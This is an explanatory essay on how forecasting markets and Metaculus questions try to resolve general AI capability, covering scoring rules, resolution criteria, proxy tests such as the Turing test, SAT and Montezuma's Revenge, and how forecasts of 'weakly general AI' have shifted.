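# Designing Forecasting Markets to Resolve General AI Capability Questions

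## What a forecasting question needs, and why general ability is hard to settle

A forecasting market is a platform that collects predictions about future events and rewards people whose predictions turn out well. This broad definition covers exchanges such as Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold, where people trade contracts on an outcome, and Metaculus, where people state probabilities and the platform scores them. Many people would like a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label for AI with broadly human-level ability, will arrive. But a platform can reward predictions only about something a judge can check, and there is no agreed way to check for general ability. Question writers therefore use a proxy, a checkable event that stands in for the broad capability.

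### Contracts and scores

A yes/no contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of a contract on a confirmed case of avian flu in the United States before 31 March 2011. Suppose such a contract costs 30 cents and a trader puts the chance at 40%. The contract is worth 40 cents to her on average, so she buys, expecting a profit of 10 cents. People who think the chance is below 30% sell. The price settles roughly where buying and selling balance, which is why people read it as a probability. It may not reflect everything traders know, because a trader with private information can sometimes earn more by releasing it slowly, or by bluffing, than by trading on it at once.

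*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a finding that prediction markets were closer to the result than polls 74% of the time across five US presidential elections. Chen and Pennock reserve these markets for events whose outcomes people can verify objectively afterwards, which excludes subjective matters, such as the quality of a film, and unmeasurable ones, such as human extinction. An election has an official winner, but whether a machine is generally capable is partly a matter of opinion, so the election record is weak evidence about markets on AGI.

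Metaculus does without the trading. A forecaster states a probability, and the platform computes a score once the outcome is in. The obvious rule would award the probability placed on the right answer, and it fails. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works through the case of a fair die, where someone who believes that a six has a 17% chance does better on average by stating 5%. A scoring rule is "proper" if honest reporting gives the best expected score, and the logarithm of the probability has that property. For a yes/no question Metaculus rescales it into a Baseline score, which comes to

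100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% earns 0. A forecast of 80% earns +68 if the answer is YES and −132 if it is NO, so somebody who really believes 80% expects 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about +28. Overstating to 99% would leave the same person with an expected score of −34.

Questions like "will X happen before 2030?", common in AI forecasting, need a further rule because they can resolve YES early but can resolve NO only at the deadline. If the platform averaged scores only over the days before the ruling, a forecaster could start near 100%, because any early ruling must be YES, and lower the forecast later. Metaculus prevents this by giving each day between an early ruling and the scheduled close a score of zero.

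### The parts of a question

Under either system, somebody has to rule on the question's outcome. This ruling, called the resolution, requires criteria, a source, a deadline and a resolver.

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine how a question resolves. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract and gives them precedence over the question's background text. Under its *Question Approval Checklist*, the headline should also claim neither more nor less than the criteria do. This standard is hard to meet when the headline is about "AGI" and the criteria are a handful of tests.

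The source is what the resolver consults, such as a statistical agency, a company statement, or the published scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems). Sources can disappear before the deadline, the date by which the event must happen. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, question writers should consider a fallback for that case. If they haven't provided one, Metaculus staff look for a functional equivalent, unless the question forbids it.

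The resolver applies the criteria. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve public questions, though for a few very important ones they defer to a named person or group, called a Resolution Council. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes Polymarket's more open process. A proposer reports the outcome to UMA, a blockchain-based system, and any participant may dispute the report during a challenge window. Holders of UMA's tokens then vote on the disputed cases, which make up under 1% of the total, according to *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026).

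A resolver may also be unable to give an answer. Metaculus marks a question Ambiguous when the facts are unclear and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question is not. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the site's historical annulment rate at about 8%. They had AI agents write 1,499 questions and estimated that about 4% needed annulling. That estimate rests on three bad questions in a hand-checked sample of 100, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the AI-written questions may need annulling as often as the human-written ones. The AI-written questions also dealt mostly with current affairs and all came due within about three months, whereas a question about AI in the 2030s has far longer to become outdated.

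### What a price estimates

Polymarket ran a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship. Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners, but the market's framework allowed only one outcome to count as true, according to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025). Even a trader who had known the result in advance would not have known what the contract would pay.

A price, in other words, estimates the chance of a YES ruling. For a question about AI, let G stand for "the general capability exists by the deadline". Then

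P(YES) = P(G) × P(YES | G) + P(not G) × P(YES | not G)

P(YES | G) is the chance of a YES ruling if the capability exists. It falls below 1 when, for example, nobody enters the capable system for the required test or the criteria include an incidental requirement. P(YES | not G) is the chance of a YES ruling if the capability doesn't exist, perhaps because a developer trained a system for that one test. Suppose the capability has a 0.4 chance of existing, P(YES | G) is 0.6, and P(YES | not G) is 0.1. The chance of a YES ruling is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30.

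Someone who takes that 30% for the chance of AGI is ten points too low, and the error can be much larger. Turning the formula round gives

P(G) = [P(YES) − P(YES | not G)] / [P(YES | G) − P(YES | not G)]

If the criteria are very strict, a real AGI might meet them by the deadline only 35% of the time, and anything less only 5% of the time. A price of 30 cents then implies an 83% chance of AGI. If the criteria are loose and those figures are 90% and 25%, the same price implies a chance of about 8%. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) complains that observers treat a market price as a deep, objective probability even when the signal beneath it is fragile. That fragility comes from trading conditions, such as thin markets and orders concentrated among a few traders, whereas the gap between G and YES would remain even if trading were perfect.

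The same numbers can be used to calculate how much a ruling would change the probability of G. In the first example, a YES raises it from 0.40 to 0.80 (0.24/0.30), and a NO lowers it to about 0.23. If the chance of a YES without the capability were 0.5 instead of 0.1, a YES would raise the probability only to 0.44, so the question would hardly be worth asking.

### How questions about AI fail

Forecasters noticed early that the wording of AI questions was itself a problem. *Dictionary* (Lagerros and Goldhaber, 2019) offered standard definitions for AI terms. For instance, a job counts as automatable if a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee, given up to six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. The same project released a database of 76 questions about AI progress, along with a catalogue of the ways technical questions go wrong.

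A term is ambiguous when it has several reasonable readings, and the catalogue's example is "AGI". *Open Problems*, a page on the dictionary's website, discusses numbering the meanings (AGI.d1, AGI.d2 and so on) or settling on one. Numbering would end arguments over what the term means, but anyone who wanted to know about AGI would have several forecasts and no rule for choosing among them.

A question is underspecified when its criteria don't cover a case that may well occur. For example, a question might resolve YES if a reputable journal article finds commercial speech recognition better than human listeners. If an article finds the software better for one kind of meeting but worse in most other settings, the criteria don't specify how to resolve the question.

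A spurious resolution follows a question's wording but contradicts the intention behind it. The catalogue gives the example of the question "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" If the US government took over General Motors for reasons related to car-making, the question would resolve YES because General Motors has a research division for self-driving cars. Cases like this increase P(YES | not G) in the formula.

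The opposite error occurs when a question resolves NO even though the capability is within reach. The project's example was a question about superhuman play at the video game Angry Birds without hard-coded knowledge. Few people were entering the yearly competition, so the forecast depended on whether anyone competent and well funded would enter, and hardly at all on how fast AI was improving.

One question in the database shows how to guard against these failures. It asked whether a neural model would reach 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021, and it could resolve YES in three ways. The first was a credible report of that score on a named set of problems. The second was a council of experts judging it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a model if it tried, which covers the case where no lab tries. The third was the council judging a result on another benchmark equally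 impressive, in case the field had switched benchmarks. The project rated the question highly robust, but its members admitted they had no good general remedy for one problem. Choosing the top scorer on a benchmark favors systems that fit the benchmark too closely, which leads to overestimates of progress on the underlying problem.

### Precision and relevance

The dictionary's announcement lists three questions in order of increasing precision and decreasing relevance. The first is whether there will be a "slow take-off", meaning a gradual transition to very advanced AI. This matters a great deal, but nobody could resolve it. The second is whether world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which is checkable but perhaps too distant for ordinary forecasting methods. The third is whether, by the end of 2020, a program will play the video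 game StarCraft II as well as DeepMind's AlphaStar using less than $10,000 of computing. Anyone could resolve this question, but it is only loosely connected to the worry that prompted the exercise.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, put this trade-off first in a list of ten challenges for forecasting tournaments on extreme risks. Rigorous answers to the questions that matter most for policy may take decades, by which time it is too late to act on them. The paper recommends a portfolio of questions instead of a single one. Metaculus gives similar advice, based on the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitely whether its criteria had been met. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test because nobody has said how to tell such a goal from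 one the creators supplied. Metaculus suggests replacing a question like this with several specific ones.

After a broad question is split into specific ones, someone still has to decide what the specific answers imply about the broad one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to quantify that step by asking experts on AI risk for simplified Bayesian networks, in effect diagrams of questions that record how informative each answer would be. The change from 0.40 to 0.80 worked out above is the simplest case of the same calculation.

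The alternative is to leave the criteria loose and rely on the resolver. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an online essay on resolving forecasts, says question writers can either put the details in at the start or state principles and set up a procedure for deciding the details later. Metaculus strongly prefers the first approach. Its guidelines call for criteria that leave little room for discretion. Its moderators reject questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which is a short time for deciding whether a machine is generally intelligent, though they allow more time for questions that are important enough.

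### What a YES would measure

Even when a question is clearly worded and the resolver is competent, it can still be unclear what a YES shows about the AI system that produced it.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In people the two go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and a person who can learn chess can learn much else. Developers can give a machine skill without that efficiency, by building in knowledge of the task or supplying practically unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. But it handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

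Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knows at the outset), its experience (how much practice it gets) and the generalization difficulty (roughly, how far the test departs from the practice). By this definition, if two systems have the same priors and practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet offers this as a working definition and accepts that others may be valid.

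It also matters who a task is new to. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations that are new to the system, while developer-aware generalization requires that they also be new to its developers. If an engineer works out the trick to one type of IQ puzzle and writes a program that applies it, the program will solve puzzles it has not encountered before. It shows system-centric generalization but not developer-aware generalization, because the engineer already knew how to solve that type of puzzle.

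A question about AI might therefore measure one of two things. The first is general learning ability, which is how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers prepared for. The second is benchmark-specific performance, a score that reflects preparation for one test and may not carry over to other tasks. The crudest form of such preparation is contamination, where the test questions, or close copies, are in the system's training data. But developers can also prepare for a test honestly, and the precise criteria that a good question needs make this easier, because every developer can see, possibly years ahead, which test will count. Adding more tests does not solve this. Chollet argues that developers can also practise for benchmarks with many tasks, as long as they know the tasks in advance.

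Not every forecaster needs to care how a machine acquired its skills. Chollet grants that performance is the right measure when the task itself is the whole goal, and somebody worried about accountancy jobs may have no interest in how a machine learned to do accounts. Sources disagree over whether performance or learning efficiency should define AGI. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the home page of a set of puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, treats "a system that can automate the majority of economically valuable work" as a useful goal but a wrong measure of intelligence, and defines AGI as matching the learning efficiency of humans. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently, but allows that such efficiency is one sign of it.

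Even Chollet's definition fits a yes/no contract badly. He holds that general intelligence is a spectrum that depends on the range of tasks and how efficiently a system learns across them, so the question writer has to choose the threshold for a "yes."

José Hernández-Orallo and co-authors divided the subject differently in 2021, into capability and generality. Arrange tasks by difficulty h, and let ψ(h) be the share of tasks at that difficulty which an agent solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. Generality depends on the curve's shape. An agent is perfectly general if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond, and it is less general the more its successes and failures are scattered. With H as the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, weighting all difficulty levels equally,

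spread S = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ)), and generality Γ = 1/S

On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, an agent that solves every task up to 5 and none above it has a capability of 5. So does an agent that solves half the tasks at every level. The first has H = 2.5, which gives it a spread of zero and infinite generality. The second has H = 5, which gives it a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2. A contract based on the average score, with equal numbers of tasks at each level, would pay the same for both.

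The measure depends on the chosen scale of difficulty, which might come from the tasks themselves or from how many agents solve each one. A different scale can change the answer. The 2021 experiments also tested agents' finished performance, not how they learned, so an agent could score as highly general after preparing for every task, even though performance gained that way would not count under Chollet's definition.

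In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of "intelligence". Part of their case is that language models rank differently on the ARC puzzles than on LMArena, a benchmark of human preference, and that high scorers on intelligence tests are not reliably better at practical tasks. These findings are a reason for caution in using such tests to forecast usefulness. They do not show that the puzzles fail to measure learning, because a test of learning need not predict which answers people like.

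The rest of the case is conceptual. Dhar and colleagues identify three assumptions in discussions of machine intelligence: that a system should do well across many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks represents what matters (stability), and that a real inner property explains success (realism). They imagine engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who assumes stability trains for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The engineer who assumes realism looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and cannot find one that serves all three sports. The engineer who wants only generality trains for all three sports and succeeds. The example is weaker than it looks because this last engineer included polo from the start.

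The mathematics also has a gap. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance over a range of tasks, then argue that averages cannot distinguish between different agents and switch to a measure of spread. Their formula for spread also differs from the 2021 formula. It adds up squared distances from the average difficulty, so it rates an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4 as less general than one that solves everything up to difficulty 2.

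Dhar and colleagues ask for a varied and representative sample of core tasks, chosen when the evaluation takes place, rather than a permanent list. A contract could adopt this by specifying the selection method in advance without naming the tasks. Developers would then have less to prepare for, but traders would be betting partly on whoever chooses the tasks.

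## A bundle of four tests: Metaculus on "weakly general AI"

One way to check for a broad capability is to require a single system to pass several narrow tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), question 3479 on Metaculus, takes this approach. The question opened on 18 January 2020 and can stay open until 2200. About 1,800 people have answered it, spreading probability over possible dates instead of giving a yes or no.

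The Metaculus question originally defined "an artificial general intelligence" as a single unified software system that could meet four criteria, "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human". The current text keeps the criteria but calls whatever meets them an "AI system", and the title now refers to "weakly general" AI. A companion question with harder tests covers "general" AI.

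### The criteria

One system has to do all of the following:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person, and the Loebner Prize was a yearly contest built on that idea.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Each schema has an ambiguous pronoun, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and the system has to work out what "it" refers to.
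3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the US college admissions exam, from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that took 600 points out of 800. The system must work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. Learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

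The system must be "unified" so that developers can't qualify by combining four specialist programs. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report on its progress while it plays the game.

A public demonstration can resolve the question, as can a confident, credible statement by the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. If people dispute a claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The question resolves to the date the system and its abilities first became public, which may be well before the vote.

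### Which clauses are about learning

In Chollet's terms, a test of learning has to control what a system knows at the start and how much it practises. The Turing test and the Winograd schemas control neither, so a developer may prepare a system for either test without limit. The Turing test is harder to prepare for, though, because the judge can ask anything, while the Winograd schemas are a fixed list of sentences.

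Of the four criteria, the Atari one comes closest to testing learning. It uses the word "learn" and caps practice at 100 hours. That cap suited the systems of 2020, which started from nothing and learned by playing. But a language model has already read much of the internet, where players have been posting maps and walkthroughs for decades. If it then clears all 24 rooms in an afternoon, its success is partly due to those walkthroughs. Unlike the SAT criterion, the Atari criterion doesn't limit prior exposure.

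The ten-exam limit is a rule against contamination that keeps a model from memorizing the test. A developer can still drill the model on millions of other mathematics problems, as long as those are arguably distinct from SAT exams.

The "unified" clause concerns generality more than learning, and recent systems have made it harder to apply. Suppose someone asks a general model to play Montezuma's Revenge, and the model writes a specialist game-playing program, trains it for 90 hours and reports the result. The three-person panel would have to decide whether a single system did everything or whether the specialist program is the kind of sub-system that the clause excludes. Such a case is now plausible. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four of Google's agents the single goal of killing the dragon at the end of the game, and the agents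 wrote 2,783 programs in achieving it.

### How systems up to late 2026 measure up

On 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, posted a tally of the four tests on X. As Blockchain.News reported in *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. These are three different OpenAI models, so the tally doesn't show that any one system had met three of the criteria.

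The Winograd entry is probably a few years too early. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original schemas and about 78% on Winogrande, a larger set that is harder to game. The mistake hardly matters now, since few people would bet against a late-2026 model on either set.

The SAT score isn't in doubt either. GPT-4 got 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section in OpenAI's tests in 2023, and models have improved enormously since. The problem is the limit of ten SAT exams in the training data. The leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't count the exams in it. Official practice exams have been online for years, and any large scrape of the web has probably collected more than ten of them. Read strictly, the clause may disqualify every leading model, including models that could pass without having seen any SAT questions. To satisfy it, a developer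 would have to filter out the exams before training and say so publicly, and there is little reason to do that for a test that stopped being impressive in 2023. The panel might well waive the clause or accept a score on a newly written exam, but forecasters have to guess whether it will.

Mollick's Turing test entry is the most debatable. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), an online essay, reconstructs the format of the 2018 final. In each of four 25-minute rounds, each of the four judges questioned one program and one person, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The conversations in which GPT-4.5 passed for human lasted five minutes. Metaculus administrators have also said they read the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because earlier Loebner judges had given the programs Winograd schemas.

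The essay argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. The judge can keep pressing on any weak point. A program also has to hide some of its abilities, since a person who instantly gave the exact population of Norway would seem suspicious. The essay grants that a program should be easy to train to do this, but the requirement means that an off-the-shelf assistant would fail and that the criterion partly measures how well a program can pretend to be less capable than it is.

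The word "reliably" is also awkward. If a program imitates people so well that the judges can only guess, it has a 1/2 chance of fooling each judge and an 11/16 chance (about 69%) of fooling at least two of the four. Even a perfect program would therefore miss the silver medal in nearly a third of contests.

Nobody can settle the matter by entering the Loebner contest, because the organizers changed its format in 2019 and later discontinued it. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), depended on the real medal. It opened in September 2021, and Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous about a month later. Question 3479 avoided that outcome because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but someone still has to decide which tests are of that type.

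### The test nobody runs

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through underground rooms, several of which are locked until he finds a key. The game is very hard for programs that learn from points because it awards so few. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) reports that DQN, the DeepMind program that mastered many other Atari games, scored nothing on it. The breakthrough was Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there.

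Carlson gave Go-Explore a budget of 60 million frames for experiments on the game, nearly three times the limit of 100 hours of play, which is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. The set-up also broke other rules. The program returned to earlier situations by loading saved copies of the game, which a player cannot do with a joystick, and it used information about rooms and keys that the researchers had built in. Even without these violations, Go-Explore would not qualify because it is a specialized program that cannot take the SAT.

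There is less evidence on how general models perform at the game. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without training it on the game. GPT-4o scored 0, compared with 4,753 for a human player. It correctly identified that it should fetch the key but consistently failed to carry out the moves.

That result is out of date, and the obvious successor does not replace it. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, tested leading models from earlier in the year, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 20 Atari games. The models often misjudged which way objects were moving, and some repeated the same moves whatever happened on the screen. Specialist programs came first in 14 of the 16 games for which Fu and colleagues could get one. But each run lasted 30 seconds, and the selection left out games with sparse feedback.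 Montezuma's Revenge is not among the 20. Leaving out such games is sensible in a benchmark meant to compare models, because researchers learn nothing from a game on which every model scores zero in 30 seconds.

Other results suggest that the newest models might manage it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in a set of unfamiliar games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In September 2026 an enthusiast who goes by CozyBlaze had the same model play the puzzle game Portal from beginning to end, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The game was paused while the model reasoned, and the model received both screenshots and the player's position. If an Atari run used the same setup, the position data would leave it open to dispute whether the model had "just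 visual inputs", but pausing seems compatible with the "equivalent" of 100 hours of play.

Cost is not much of an obstacle for a company that trains leading models. The Portal run took 3,336 calls to the game's controls and would have cost $571 at list prices, or about 17 cents a call. Fu and colleagues used ten actions per second and up to ten actions per query. At that rate, 100 hours of Atari would take at least 360,000 queries, which would cost about $60,000 at 17 cents each. This estimate is rough because the two set-ups differ, and a model that learned quickly would need only a fraction of the 100 hours.

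No one has much motive to settle the question. Google's researchers chose Minecraft, where winning took more than 27 hours of coordinated work and was a better advertisement for agents that write software. Researchers who study exploration still use Montezuma's Revenge, but they run small specialist programs to compare exploration methods. Metaculus forecasters compete only for points. An enthusiast could run the Atari test for fun, as CozyBlaze did with Portal, and might succeed, but the question would still depend on the SAT clause, and only the developer knows the facts needed to judge that. A developer could settle the question with one credible statement but would gain very little by doing so.

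### Multiplying the probabilities

A bundle in which every test is compulsory behaves differently from an average. Suppose that by some date a system has a 0.9 chance of meeting each of three criteria and a 0.3 chance of meeting the fourth. If the four are independent,

P(all four) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.22

The average of the four chances is 0.75, so somebody who looks at the criteria one by one may come away thinking that the bundle is nearly complete. (A rule that required any three of the four would give 0.80.)

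Independence is a strong assumption, since a system that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. Without it, the probability of passing all four tests can be anywhere from 0 to 0.30. It can't exceed 0.30 because that is the chance of passing the hardest test. Progress on the other three therefore adds little. If the tests are independent, raising each of those three from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the product from 0.22 to 0.29, while doubling the fourth to 0.6 lifts it to 0.44.

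The fourth number is itself the product of two probabilities. A 0.3 might combine a 0.75 chance that some system can do the task with a 0.4 chance that, if so, anybody demonstrates it. Suppose that after a year of progress, the three easier criteria rise to 0.99 and the chance that some system can clear the Atari game rises to 0.95, but developers have moved on to other games, so the chance that anybody demonstrates it falls to 0.2. The forecast is then 0.99³ × 0.95 × 0.2, or about 0.18, which is lower than a year earlier even though every ability in the bundle has become more likely.

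### A date that kept its distance

Forecasters did move the date later while systems improved. Copies of the question's page give these medians:

| Page as it stood in | Median forecast | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 24 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 22 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 |
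| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 11 to 14 |

The December 2024 figure was a low point. An earlier Metaculus median, based on slightly fewer forecasters, was 21 October 2027. Before that, forecasters had been much more hopeful. In May 2023, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, they gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all the criteria by July 2024, which its author found hard to imagine. *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that on 10 March 2026 Mollick shared Stefan Schubert's observation that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

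Between December 2024 and June 2026, the median date moved eighteen months later, matching the time that had passed. A constant monthly chance of success can produce that pattern. Suppose that each month there is a chance of just under 3% that somebody demonstrates or announces a qualifying system. The median wait is then 24 months, and it is still 24 months after a year and a half in which nothing happens. A forecast could easily behave this way if it depends on whether somebody gets round to demonstrating or announcing a system, but it shouldn't if it depends on steadily growing ability, because the remaining distance ought to shrink.

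A constant monthly chance fits the forecasts only loosely, though. With a median of 24 months, it would put a quarter of the probability within 10 months and three quarters within 48. The Metaculus figures were fairly close to this in December 2024, at about 9 and 58 months, but by June 2026 they had spread to about 5 and 69. That looks more like a disagreement, with some forecasters expecting a ruling any day and others suspecting that nobody will ever run the test.

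A narrower question gives some idea of how much of the delay forecasters attributed to the Atari game. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes of play, a two-hundredth of the time allowed in question 3479. In August 2025 its median was 28 February 2026, nearly 14 months before the Metaculus median for the whole bundle. This suggests that the game accounted for only part of the wait, but the evidence is thin because 61 people had answered the narrow question and 1,674 the broad one. By November 2025 the narrow question's median had also moved two months later.

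Most recently, though, the Metaculus median moved more than nine months earlier, to 3 September 2027. That date comes from a copy of the page stored between July and October 2026, when the question was still open and half of the forecast probability lay between September 2026 and November 2029.

### The title and the small print

This forecast estimates when a system will pass four particular short tests, but readers tend to quote it as the date when AGI will arrive. Critics object that a system could pass all four and still be unable to replace most office workers. One critic adds that nobody can tell whether forecasters are answering the criteria or their own idea of AGI. The usual reply is that forecasters do read the criteria, because they are scored on them, and that the fault lies with people who quote the date without the criteria.

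A play-money market on Manifold provides some evidence for the reply. The market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, borrowed the Metaculus question. One trader bet on NO, citing "Montezuma's revenge" and the "unified system" requirement.

The Metaculus page itself suggests otherwise. In October 2025 it listed five "key factors" that users had proposed and voted on, none of which mentioned the Loebner Prize, the SAT or Atari. The most popular was a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, followed by a joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, with 22. The rest concerned power grids and export controls, contracts for computing power, and the reliability of agents. The companion question is also suggestive, because its median moved earlier too, from February 2033 to November 2030 between June and autumn 2026, although its tests are different and much harder. A general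 feeling that AI was moving faster would cause that shift, unlike news about Montezuma's Revenge.

The crowd probably includes both kinds of forecaster, and the median blends their answers, so the number is hard to use even for somebody who has read the criteria. If everyone answered the small print, a reader could in principle work back from the forecast to the chance of general ability, using the formula that separates a YES ruling from the capability itself. When an unknown share of the crowd is answering the title instead, the reader can't apply the formula reliably, because the median is no longer a clear estimate of the chance of a YES ruling.

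## Long adversarial Turing tests as the deciding event

The Turing test is the only one of the four criteria in Metaculus' question on "weakly general" AI with a judge who can choose each question after reading the last answer. Several question writers have made a longer, harder Turing test decide all or a large part of how their question resolves, because it is hard to prepare for a judge who can ask anything. Jones and Bergen note in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) that most benchmarks are narrow and static, so a high score may come from memorized answers. A developer can still prepare a model for the format of a conversation, for instance by teaching it to type like a person.

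In an "adversarial" Turing test, the judges do their best to identify the machine, and the human participants (called confederates or foils) do their best to prove that they are human.

### Three sets of rules

The oldest of these contests is a $20,000 bet, payable to charity, between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kurzweil says one will. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet under rules Kurzweil set out in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002).

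A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, appoints three judges and three human foils whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The judges then mark each candidate as human or machine and rank the four by how human they seemed. For the computer to pass, at least two judges must mark it as human, and its median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two foils.

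These rules require at least three such trials per session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass. Suppose a program imitates people perfectly, so that each judge ranks the four candidates at random and marks only the last one as a machine. Counting the possible rankings gives the program a 9/16 chance (56%) of passing a trial. In a three-trial session, it wins 92% of the time if one pass is enough, but only 18% of the time if it must pass all three. The committee writes the detailed procedures, so it could set the required number of passes, preferably before anyone has seen a result.

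Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Question 5121, 2020) also requires a two-hour test. According to Manifold's market of the same name, which copies the criteria, participants can exchange images and audio files as well as text, and judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favor the humans. The criteria don't specify the number of judges or a pass mark beyond "reliably". One demonstration is enough if Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed.

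The third contest, Manifold's *AGI When?*, resolves to the year in which a system exists that can pass a "high quality, adversarial" Turing test. Manifold uses it for the large clock on its AI page. Its rules, described as a draft, refer traders to the Long Bets wager and Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) for criteria. In the Metaculus question, "informed" means that all the judges and confederates have expert knowledge of how AI systems fail. The pass mark is lenient, though, because at least half the judges need only rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the confederates. With five confederates, a program that every judge ranked second to last would pass, whereas that ranking would fail under the Long Bets rules.

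| | Long Bets wager | Metaculus 5121 | Manifold's *AGI When?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours per candidate, text only | Two hours, with text, images and audio | Not fixed; the models it cites use two hours |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Told to ask hard questions; number not fixed | Trying to unmask the AI; number not fixed |
| Confederates | Three, unknown to the judges | Number not fixed | Trying to prove they are human; number not fixed |
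| Pass mark | Two of three judges, plus the ranking | "Reliably" | Not fixed |
| Who runs it | The committee | Anybody, subject to Metaculus' approval | Nobody in particular |

### The other criteria in question 5121

The conversation is one of four criteria in question 5121. The same "unified" system must also:

- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robotic hardware;
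- average at least 90% on a question-answering benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that spans many fields, with at least 75% in every one of them;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only one answer per problem.

The two benchmarks are published lists of questions, so they have the weakness that the conversation was meant to avoid. The model car task has a different problem, which is that somebody must connect the system to a robot, or its developers must credibly state that it could build the car. Until one of these happens, even an AI that could do every office job would not meet the criteria. This requirement suits forecasters who want "general" to include physical work, but for those interested only in intellectual work, it is incidental and makes a YES less likely even if the capability exists.

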